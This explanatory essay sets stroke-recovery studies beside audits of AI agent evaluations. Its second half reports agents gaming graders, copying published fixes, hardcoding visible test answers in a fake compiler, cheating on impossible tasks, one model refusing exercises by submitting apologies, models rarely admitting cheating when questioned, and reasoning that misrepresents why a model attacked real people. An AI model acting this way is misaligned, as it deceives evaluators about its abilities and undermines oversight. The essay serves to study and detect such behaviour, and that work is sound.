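The Roundtable wants researchers to combine these assays with a functional task, preferably drinking from a glass. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* (Saes, Mohamed Refai and colleagues, 2022) says patients should join a study within a week of the stroke and take the tests at fixed times, at least in weeks 1, 12 and 26, with at least 15 repetitions of each movement. The fixed times matter because patients improve fastest at the start. If one hospital tests at discharge in week 3 and another in week 6, a difference between their patients may only reflect the three extra weeks of recovery.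 Researchers also test healthy people of similar age to measure how far the patients' movement still is from normal.

The assays indicate how much of the underlying ability has returned, and the functional task shows the combined effect of recovery and compensation. If the assay results stay flat while drinking improves, compensation is the likely explanation. But researchers can't subtract one measure from the other, because grip strength in kilograms can't be converted into drinking time in seconds.

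A gap between the two kinds of test can also arise without compensation. Saes and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Wagner and colleagues, the only one in their review to follow patients with both performance assays and a functional task. The accuracy and directness of the patients' reaches returned to normal, but their grip strength and control of individual joints did not. Saes and colleagues see this as consistent with a mixture of recovery and compensation, while Wagner and colleagues suggested that some everyday movements may not require full capacity. A person with a weak grip can still reach normally for a cup. A researcher would need to find something abnormal in the reach itself to call it compensation.

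### A therapy that raised scores without better control

Constraint-induced movement therapy restrains the better hand, usually in a mitt, and has the patient practise everyday tasks with the impaired one. In trials, it has improved use of the impaired arm. Kitago and colleagues wanted to know whether patients regained normal control or learned to compensate.

The researchers enrolled ten people at least ten months after their strokes, and analysed data from nine. For two weeks, each person practised activities such as folding clothes, writing and playing Jenga for an average of nearly two and a half hours each weekday. The researchers tested everyone twice before the therapy and once after it, so that they could measure how much patients improved just by getting used to the tests and compare that with the change after therapy.

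| Measure | Change between the two early tests | Change after therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Action Research Arm Test (function, maximum 57) | −0.8 | +5.4 |
| Fugl-Meyer (impairment, maximum 66) | −0.9 | +4.1 |
| Arm and wrist kinematic measures | reference for comparison | no significant extra improvement |

In the kinematic tests, patients made quick, supported reaches to targets 8 cm away and did a similar pointing task with the wrist. Neither the straightness nor the accuracy of the movements improved significantly. Kitago and colleagues concluded that the therapy had taught patients to compensate at specific tasks and had left their impairment largely unchanged.

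One objection is that the patients' control of the arm did improve, but only in the activities they had practised. The researchers find this implausible, since healthy people can do the supported reach almost immediately. They compare such an improvement to a patient getting better at typing without getting better at moving single fingers. This reply is strong for planar reaching, which needs little more than basic control of two joints.

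The small sample is a bigger problem. For most of the arm measures, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an improvement equal to half of the patients' deficit. The chance was at least 88% for three wrist measures, which also did not improve, so the result is some evidence that movement did not improve. But a study of nine patients with no control group can't establish what a widely used therapy does.

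The researchers also inferred compensation without recording it. They measured constrained movements in which patients could not compensate, but not how the same patients moved during the Action Research Arm Test. Greater strength could explain some of the gap. A patient who has become better at holding up the arm will find it easier to lift objects, but that strength does not help when a cushion of air supports the forearm. To show that patients compensated, the researchers would also have needed to record how they moved during the test.

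### The first weeks after a stroke

The same question about strength arises in a study of early recovery, *A Short and Distinct Time Window for Recovery of Arm Motor Control* (2017). Cortes and colleagues tested the same 18 patients about 1.5, 5, 14, 27 and 54 weeks after stroke. They used the usual clinical scales and a planar reaching task that supported the arm and restrained the trunk.

Cortes and colleagues found that control of the arm improved until week 5 and then stopped. Scores on the Fugl-Meyer and the Action Research Arm Test, and the strength of the biceps, improved about as much between weeks 5 and 54 as they had between weeks 1.5 and 5. Someone who looked only at the clinical scales would therefore think the arm was still recovering long after its control had stopped improving.

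An earlier study by Van Kordelaar and colleagues, which Saes and colleagues summarise, supports this. Patients regained the ability to move their joints independently of one another only in the first five weeks, while their Fugl-Meyer scores rose until week eight. If control returns only in this period, therapies that aim to restore it need to begin early.

Not all the later improvement is compensation, though. Cortes and colleagues suggest that increasing strength raised the Fugl-Meyer scores and that learned compensation raised the Action Research Arm Test scores. The Roundtable counts weakness as an impairment caused by stroke, so a patient whose grip returns in week 10 is still recovering in that respect, not compensating.

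Gutterman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Their study included more tests of daily movement but controlled less for compensation. In five sessions over six months, 20 patients reached for a small cube and a round object, picked them up and moved them. Scores improved significantly until day 120 on the Box and Block Test, and until day 45 on the Fugl-Meyer and the Action Research Arm Test. Most of the kinematic measures, including the duration and straightness of the reach, improved significantly only between days 15 and 30, but smoothness improved again between days 60 and 120.

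Gutterman and colleagues' own estimates cast doubt on their claim that most of the kinematic measures reached a plateau after day 30. Reaches became 17.8 milliseconds faster per day between days 15 and 30, or about 270 milliseconds in total. Over the next 15 days, the estimated rate was still 11.4 milliseconds per day, and it then declined gradually. The estimates from day 30 to day 180 add up to about 400 milliseconds, more than the improvement between days 15 and 30. With 20 patients and corrections for multiple tests, these later changes were not statistically significant, but that does not show that improvement had stopped.

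This study also cannot show how patients continued to move more blocks, because all the markers were on the hand and fingers. Gutterman and colleagues mention compensatory use of the trunk as a possible explanation, but their cameras did not record the trunk.

### Nearly normal scores, different movements

Thrane and colleagues did record it in the Gothenburg study. They tested 56 patients from a hospital stroke unit up to six times between three days and a year after the stroke, and compared them with 60 healthy people. The table gives the medians for some of the measures.

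| Measure | 3 days | 3 months | 12 months | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement time | 9.4 s | 6.7 s | 7.3 s | 6.4 s |
| Peak hand velocity | 45 cm/s | 57 cm/s | 56 cm/s | 62 cm/s |
| Peak speed of elbow extension | 75°/s | 87°/s | 90°/s | 103°/s |
| Trunk displacement | 43 mm | 44 mm | 35 mm | 29 mm |

At three months, the patients took about as long to drink as healthy people, and their median Fugl-Meyer score was 65 out of 66. But they straightened the elbow more slowly, held the upper arm further out to the side while drinking, and leaned further forward. All three differences remained after a year. The researchers had placed the glass where a person could reach it with the better arm without leaning, so distance alone did not force anyone to lean.

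The researchers modelled each patient's changes over time and found that trunk displacement improved, mostly in the first three months. The medians seem to show no improvement in that period because the patients who joined later, once they could lift a glass, had more severe impairments.

*Recovery of kinematic arm function in well-performing people with subacute stroke* (Thrane, Alt Murphy and Sunnerhagen, 2018) likewise describes abnormal movements in people whose clinical scores suggest complete or nearly complete recovery. This is good evidence that the scales miss some abnormal movement, but it is less certain that patients should worry about it. The extra 15 mm of lean at three months is below the 20 mm that Thrane and colleagues treat as a meaningful change. The patients also had mostly mild or moderate strokes, since the study required them to be able to drink with the impaired arm.

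Compensation is easier to see in people with greater impairments. Thouant, Cocco and colleagues (2025), in *Compensation Strategies in Post-Stroke Individuals*, attached seven motion sensors to 31 patients and 31 healthy people during a modified Box and Block Test with ten blocks. On the standard test, the patients moved 37 blocks in a minute with the impaired arm, compared with 65 for healthy people using their non-dominant arm. The sensors showed that the patients' elbows contributed less to the movement and that their trunks twisted by an average of about 20°, compared with 6° in healthy people.

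The researchers also gave each patient a compensation score from 0 to 10 for the wrist, trunk and shoulder. By this score, 84% compensated with the wrist, 81% with the trunk and 68% with the shoulder. These percentages deserve less trust than the averages. The score measures how far a patient's average joint angle is from the healthy average, and a deviation of 10% counts as compensation. Healthy people vary far more than that. Their average wrist angle was about 17° with a standard deviation of 17°, so the same rule would classify a large share of them as compensating too. Thouant and colleagues call the scale exploratory and say it still needs validation.

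### What a measure means depends on the task

Saes and colleagues looked for studies that measured reaching at least twice, beginning in the first six months after a stroke. They found 32, with 1,259 patients and 46 kinematic measures. None of the studies explicitly addressed the distinction between recovery and compensation, though most used tools that could have helped to separate the two. Half restrained the trunk, but only three set out to measure how it moved.

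Movement measures need interpretation even in a careful study. A patient may move slowly because of weak muscles, or may slow down deliberately to be more accurate. Extra velocity peaks can come from poor control or from corrections that bring a badly aimed hand to the target. One study in the review therefore suggested that jerk might measure compensation, although most researchers use smoothness as a sign of good movement.

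The instructions also affect how a low peak velocity should be interpreted. Thrane and colleagues asked patients to drink at a comfortable speed, Gutterman and colleagues encouraged theirs to go as fast as possible, and Kitago and colleagues froze the cursor after a fifth of a second so that nobody could correct a movement partway through. A low peak velocity may reflect preference in the first study but is much more likely to reflect inability in the other two.

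Some measures are below normal in one task and above normal in another. In the study by Scano and colleagues, the most severely impaired patients flexed the shoulder less than healthy people when reaching forward (32° versus 84°) but more when bringing the hand to the mouth (34° versus 18°), though patients varied so much that the second difference was not statistically significant. More shoulder flexion would therefore look like recovery in the reaching task but compensation in the hand-to-mouth task.

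The difference also appears in healthy people. In *Characterization of stroke-related upper limb motor impairments across various upper limb activities*, Schwarz, Bhagubai and colleagues (2022) recorded 26 patients and five healthy people doing 20 everyday activities. Gestures such as waving involved larger shoulder movements and higher speeds, while grasping objects involved more movement of the trunk, forearm and wrist. Saes and colleagues conclude more generally that no kinematic measure can be interpreted apart from the task that produced it. Some researchers, including Cortes and colleagues, try to avoid choosing among dozens of measures by comparing the whole path of the hand with healthy paths. Cortes and colleagues could do this because their supported reach already prevented compensation. In a free reach, the same comparison would miss a patient who compensates by leaning.

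Researchers also need a norm from healthy people doing the same task, and 24 of the 32 studies had none. The result also depends on which healthy people are used. Nibras and colleagues compared patients who were 59 on average with volunteers who were 23 or 24, and they acknowledge that older people may coordinate their joints differently even without a stroke. A patient who moves like a healthy person of the same age could therefore be classified as compensating.

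Healthy people of the same age also differ. Caronni and colleagues point out that some lean a little when they reach for a glass, while others use only the arm. In Gothenburg, the middle half of the healthy group leaned between about 20 and 43 mm, so the median patient's lean of 44 mm at three months was barely outside that range. A group comparison can show that patients lean more than they otherwise would, but to know whether a single patient who leans 40 mm has changed, researchers would need a recording from before the stroke, which hardly anyone has.

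## Reading the record of how an AI agent reached its answer

The harness saves a transcript while an AI agent works, so an evaluator can read how the agent did a task, but there is a lot to read. In an early study, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had nine models make ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long.

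Reading even part of the record changed how some of the pass rates should be interpreted. One model refused to do the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology instead of an answer. These refusals counted as failures, but they didn't show that the model lacked the skill.

Some researchers measure how a run unfolds, much as stroke researchers measure the speed and smoothness of movement. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reduces coding transcripts to sequences of standard actions and compares them with reference runs. Runs that solved the task still differed in when they made progress, how much of their work failed and how much they cost. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of passing runs involved blind retries, missing checks or disordered work. Such flaws might make a user trust the agent less,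 but they are not workarounds. Most audits look more narrowly for steps that let the agent pass without the ability the test was meant to measure.

### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to the British institute. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. For example, one task asked models to make a server unresponsive by using a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o passed by overloading the server instead. In the earlier example of the faulty programs, copying a published repair is solution contamination and printing the expected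 outputs is grader gaming.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used AI models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. It identifies any cheating and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases in which the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

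Successful cheating was rare. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, models passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws. Attempts were much more common. On a set of hacking challenges, CAISI found that all 14 models tried at least once to guess the secret answer without solving the challenge, though none of the guesses worked. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and audits of newer ones have found far more cheating.

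### HackDetect and the size of the distortion

A suspicious step in a transcript does not always affect the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore call a score misleading only when they have evidence that the test exposed a way around the intended ability, that the agent used it, and that the resulting work received credit.

HackDetect works on saved records of agent runs. A program first picks out passages that might matter, such as one where the agent opens a private file, without deciding whether anything was wrong. A judge model then compares each passage with what the task was supposed to measure and the resources the agent was allowed to use. Finally, the researchers check that the events the judge cited appear in the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output.

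In one task, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task identified a published design with 60 comparisons as the best known. The agent submitted that design, with no sign of having searched for one, and received full marks. This case meets all three conditions, although the agent broke no obvious rule.

A score is not misleading if the agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use its contents, or copies hidden answers but gets no credit for them. A score can mislead even when the agent did nothing clever, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. HackDetect departs from the three conditions in this case because only the grading is at fault.

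Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. Their results add up to 431 records, or 18%, with a problem that affected the score. That average means little because 331 of the 431 came from Frontier Science, a set of science problems on which agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. The 331 were 67% of the 494 passing attempts on that benchmark. On AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation tasks, the rate was also 67%, but from only 36 records. No other set of records exceeded 22%, and five had no problems. The researchers chose five of the sets because they already looked suspicious, so the rates for those sets are not estimates for whole benchmarks.

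To measure the distortion, they subtract the score an agent gets on the same task without the workaround from the score it got with it:

gap = score with the workaround − score without it

They could calculate this in only five cases, where a suitable comparison existed.

| What gave the agent its score | Gap, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| A loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
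| Feedback during the task revealed the answers | 0.835 |
| The order of the variables revealed which caused which | 0.621 |
| The solution was in a published paper | 0.447 |

These gaps show that a workaround can account for most of a score, but they are too few and too unusual to give a typical figure. The second and third come from another benchmark's developers, and the fourth comes from a test that the researchers built for the purpose.

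Shao and colleagues describe the last gap, 0.447, as the effect of removing access to the answer, but it is exactly the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). The runs that did not match may have differed in other ways. For example, an agent that searches badly may also reason badly, and would then have scored lower even if no agent had been able to find the paper.

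### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked only at successes. They work at Scale AI, the company behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and they audited 3,810 passing transcripts from that benchmark and four others. They gave each pass one of three labels:

- legitimate, if the solution reflects the ability the task was meant to measure
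- unearned, if it does not
- unearned violation, if there is also evidence that the agent knowingly used a bypass or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.

In one violation, an agent that had been told the first six characters of the correct answer invented a number that made its output begin with them. Another agent wrote the seven tests it had been asked for but put them in a new file when the instructions required an existing one. The grader should have failed this work but passed it, which is more a sign of lax grading than of dishonesty by the agent.

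Two AI judges with opposite tasks reviewed every transcript. If the first judge called a pass legitimate, the second tried to establish a violation, without knowing the first verdict. If the first judge called the pass unearned, the second tested whether the evidence held up. A different model settled disagreements. The default was to treat a pass as legitimate, which should make false accusations less likely.

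On SWE-bench Pro, the researchers compared models only on tasks that the models in each comparison had passed. They counted a task if any passing attempt involved a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
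| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the violations involved solutions left in the software's saved history. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 was largely due to new cheating. Fable 5 committed violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse was true of only one task.

The falls in the violation rate are harder to interpret because the set of passed tasks changed. If a model stops copying the answer and fails the task as a result, that task is no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so the change in tasks explains only about seven points of the fall.

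Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 (36 instead of 49), but it passed more without a detected violation (32 instead of 13). The lower total is therefore not good evidence that it became worse at programming. The rise from 13 to 32 does not prove that its ability increased either, because Fable 5 might have been able to solve many of those tasks honestly.

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the declines to better alignment. They had not given every model the same access to the internet or to the software's history, so the newest models may have been able to find fewer answers. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also raises the possibility that a future model with fewer visible faults has learned to evade detection. That seems less likely for this kind of cheating, since an agent that fetches a solution leaves a record of doing so.

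### How 87% agreement can be weak agreement

Two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts to check the judges. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of them (87%). But their kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.25, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Both figures are correct, because nearly all the passes in the sample looked unearned. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other, and only one breakdown fits the published figures. Both called 33 passes unearned and one legitimate, while the harsher researcher alone called the other five unearned. The harsher one therefore used the label for 38 of the 39 passes and the other for 33. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 82.8% of the time:

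(38/39 × 33/39) + (1/39 × 6/39) = 0.828

That leaves 17.2 percentage points for improving on chance, and the researchers gained only 4.3 of them, about a quarter. Similarly, two weather forecasters in a desert could agree almost every day by always predicting sunshine, and it would take more rainy days to find out whether they can forecast rain.

The two researchers chose the same one of three labels in 31 cases, and the AI judges matched them every time. But the researchers labeled only one of the 31 a legitimate pass, so this result gives almost no information about how often the judges would accuse an honest agent. The comparison also left out the eight cases where the researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The 0% violation rate for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence, because judges that were quick to accuse would very likely have flagged at least one of the 96 tasks.

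### When AI judges err

Checks with more varied cases suggest that AI judges are useful but miss things. Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 Frontier Science records. It found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest derivations. If HackDetect were equally accurate on all 494 passing records, the true number of copied solutions would be closer to 400 than to 331.

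*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of three judges to look for copied solutions in coding transcripts. People agreed with the vote in 87.8% of cases about whether an agent had tried to copy a solution, and in 82.3% about whether it had succeeded. Agreement about attempts was highest, at 95%, when agents had internet access and were not told to work independently. When they were told to, cheating was rarer and agreement about attempts ranged from 77% to 89%.

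Long transcripts are also hard to judge as a whole. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had kept its working environment intact. They did worse at deciding whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action and working out the combined result.

Human labels are also imperfect. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports 88% agreement between AI judges and two people, who agreed with each other 93% of the time. The categories that were hardest for the judges were also hardest for the people.

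Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut planted in the data. Two judges agreed on whether the agent had cheated in 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. They agreed less on one kind of task, in which the data were pure noise and an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. One judge found cheating in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%, and kappa fell to 0.52. Under the researchers' rules, an agent that had looked at the answers was cheating only if its final solution depended on them. A judge can identify a copied file fairly easily, but whether a solution depended on the answers is much less certain.

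### What models write about their own cheating

Asking a model how it reached its answer would be simpler than reading the record. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described an attempt to question five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute had tested them on hacking tasks with explicit limits and used an AI monitor to search the transcripts for attempts to go outside those limits. All five models made such attempts, and the frequency did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

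When the researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of the other answers may have been honest mistakes about what the rules allowed, and the institute uses the word "cheating" without assuming that the models intended to deceive.

The written reasoning was not much more reliable. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating step. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for each action how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the actions the monitor flagged. Other models considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it.

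Prasad and colleagues found more openness, with six of their seven agents naming the shortcut or questioning their own method in at least 88% of the runs that both judges considered cheating. The two results are compatible, since a model may mention a shortcut somewhere in a long run without explaining itself when it takes it. An admission is therefore good evidence that a model recognised what it was doing, but readers can't infer much from the absence of one.

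Even detailed reasoning can be misleading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model attempted an attack on real people unconnected to its task. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who believed the written reasoning would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake.

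The wording of the prompt also makes intent harder to judge. Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking for existing solutions, and with internet access the three models tried to find one in 61% to 90% of runs on one benchmark. When the prompt told them to work independently, this fell to between 10% and 14%. Many of the original attempts may therefore have been reasonable responses to a vague prompt. But in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a rule against such shortcuts reduced cheating only from 60% to 54%, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

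An agent's intent has little bearing on whether its score measures an ability. An agent that copies a repair in good faith has still not shown that it can diagnose the fault. Intent does matter for deciding what to do next, because clearer instructions may be enough for an agent that misunderstood the rules but not for one that ignored them.

The percentages in these audits are not comparable. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes 20, ten of them by copying, and tries but fails to copy in another 30. CAISI would report 10%, because it counts successful cheating as a share of all transcripts. The British institute would report 40%, because it also counts failed attempts to cheat. Scale AI, which audited only passing runs, would report 50%.

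### Hard tasks and the search for an answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models would look for an existing answer when there was none to find. Gui ran nine models three times each on 20 tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux, with the internet blocked and later versions of the code removed from the software's history. Nearly all the models searched anyway. They typically began with an honest attempt and, when it stalled, searched the project's history and then, in some cases, the rest of the machine.

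No model searched when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, while harder tasks tended to prompt more of the models to search. The evidence for this trend is suggestive rather than strong, because Gui chose all 20 tasks for being challenging and measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varies between attempts. That variation would be low for an impossible task as well as an easy one. Prasad and colleagues' results are consistent with the trend, however. Agents cheated in 71% of runs with 100 rows of data and 48% with 100,000, perhaps because more data made the pattern easier to find honestly. One of the three kinds of task did not show this decline.

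If difficulty does lead agents to search for workarounds, they will be most common on the tasks that best distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. METR ran short of data on these tasks when it discarded the cheating runs.

Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers in training environments where the answers were available. This is plausible, since Xiaomi's developers found copied fixes in their own training tasks, but Gui observed only the finished models. Not all models have this habit. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged on only one task, a build failure where inspecting the installed software was a normal part of the work.

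One of Gui's transcripts also shows a limit of this kind of evidence. A model working on a video decoder wrote that it recalled a fix in the official version of the code. It tried to download that version, failed, and then wrote a fix. It may have designed the fix by analysing the code in front of it, or it may have written down what it remembered. The visible steps could look the same either way.

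Researchers disagree on how to treat such recall. Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut if the agent acts on a solution it has reconstructed from memory, but their judges can identify this only when the transcript contains evidence of it. Shao and colleagues exclude answers memorised in training from HackDetect's scope. In a test of whether a model can diagnose an unfamiliar fault, recall is a workaround, and it may be the only one that leaves no step for an auditor to find.

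## Closing the other route: shortcut tests and sealed reruns

A transcript can show that an agent copied an answer, but not whether it could have succeeded without copying. An evaluator can find out by removing the workaround and repeating the test. On this view, a higher score reflects a true capability gain only if it holds up without the workaround. The method is older than AI, and its most famous success was with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

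### The horse that watched people's heads

In the early 1900s, a German mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to read, count and do sums, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then tested whether the horse could answer without help.

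Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody else could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49 trials. In one of these, the card showed an 8 and Hans tapped 14 times, but he tapped 8 times once the questioner knew the number. To test addition, two people each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans knew both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

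Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out the possibility that Hans was tired whenever he failed. To find out how the answer reached the horse, he fitted Hans with large blinders. With the questioner out of sight, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans got 89% of 56 right. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Hans had been watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realising it when he reached the right number.

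An earlier attempt had failed because von Osten would accept only small blinders, and Hans could sometimes see past them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of these right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner. By that count, Hans answered 34 of 64 questions correctly without seeing the questioner, so he appeared not to need the cue.

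### Shortcuts learned in training

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the same problem in AI. The workaround here is a shortcut, a cue or rule that a model learns in training and that works on the test data but fails when conditions change. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token in the picture, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

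The simplest example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A model could follow many rules to classify the pictures, and the usual tests do not distinguish all of them.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures with the same layout | Pictures with the shapes moved |
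|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by the position of the shape | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by the outline of the shape | Works | Works | Works |

Researchers normally test a model on new examples of the same kind as the training examples (the third column). The position rule does as well on these examples as the intended rule. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned the position rule, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

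Moving the shapes exposes only this shortcut. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network that counted white pixels would still pass until the researchers varied the sizes too.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of this kind differs clearly from the training data, has a well-defined right answer and is hard for most current models. The last condition keeps researchers from wasting time on easy tests. But if they choose a test because models fail it, they can't treat the failure rate as typical of what happens when conditions change.

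### A sentence pair that separates two methods

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". They designed the test so that a shortcut leads to a predictable mistake.

A model could correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" by understanding both sentences, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Swapping the two nouns in the first sentence separates these methods, because "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not imply "The actor paid the judge".

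The word-matching rule is attractive because it usually works in the standard training data, where 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. Word matching or a similar rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

The four models tested included BERT, then among the best. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the simple rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules failed. BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

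Since each question had only two answers, a model guessing at random would have scored about 50%. The models' near-zero scores mean they were consistently applying the wrong rule. People found HANS fairly hard too, and paid online workers averaged 76%. But their accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of pair, so they were probably not relying on word matching.

Most of the models did very well after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, so the earlier failure did not show that the models were incapable of the task. Other research had already found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but the original training data had apparently not taught it to use that information for this task. But some of the improvement was narrow. BERT scored 0% on one group of passive sentences left out of the extra training, possibly because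 it had now learned that passive sentences imply nothing.

These experiments are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have used altered tasks and hidden tests to find workarounds in much more capable systems.

### Planted shortcuts and impossible tasks

The shortcuts that Prasad and colleagues planted in BaitBench work much like the positions of the stars and moons. In one task, an agent has to predict a number for each row of a table. The rows come in groups, which could be repeated readings from the same device, and the number has three parts:

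number to predict = part that depends on the other columns + the device's own offset + noise

The public test contains the same devices as the training data. Suppose the other columns imply a value of 10 for one device, and its offset is 3. An agent that averages the device's earlier readings gets about 13, which is nearly right. Every device in the hidden test is new, so this agent has no earlier readings to average. An agent that learned how the other columns affect the reading can still use them to predict 10.

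Across seven agents and three tasks, AI judges classed 57% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi's was low partly because it recorded no experiments in over half of its runs. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median increase in error from the public test to the hidden one was 1.005 in runs classed as reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their classifications. Some loss is normal, since 72% of the other runs also did slightly worse on the hidden test.

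"Reward hacking" may be too harsh a term for some of these runs. Averaging a device's earlier readings is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and in half of the runs the agent's only instruction was to improve its public score. The hidden test shows that the public score overstated how well these solutions would predict readings from new devices.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini took the opposite approach in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), removing the honest route and leaving only the workarounds. They used a model to change the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In a task about prime numbers, for example, a changed test might require the program to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers prompted agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass was a violation. For tasks based on real bugs, they discarded a changed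 test if the original fix or an empty submission still passed it.

GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real bugs, but only 2.9% of a set based on short, self-contained problems. Its cheating rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On another set of short problems, the rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

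With this design, nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest. But *ImpossibleBench* measures how readily a model uses a workaround when nothing else can succeed. A model that cheats on an impossible task might solve the original version honestly, so evaluators cannot estimate ability by subtracting the cheating rate from an ordinary score.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

A developer who gives an agent a set of tests can keep others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent could see and run tests of individual features. The hidden tests combined those features, as the written specification required. The measure is a subtraction:

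gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One agent built a supposed compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions). The program contained a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software discarded it because the table scored higher.

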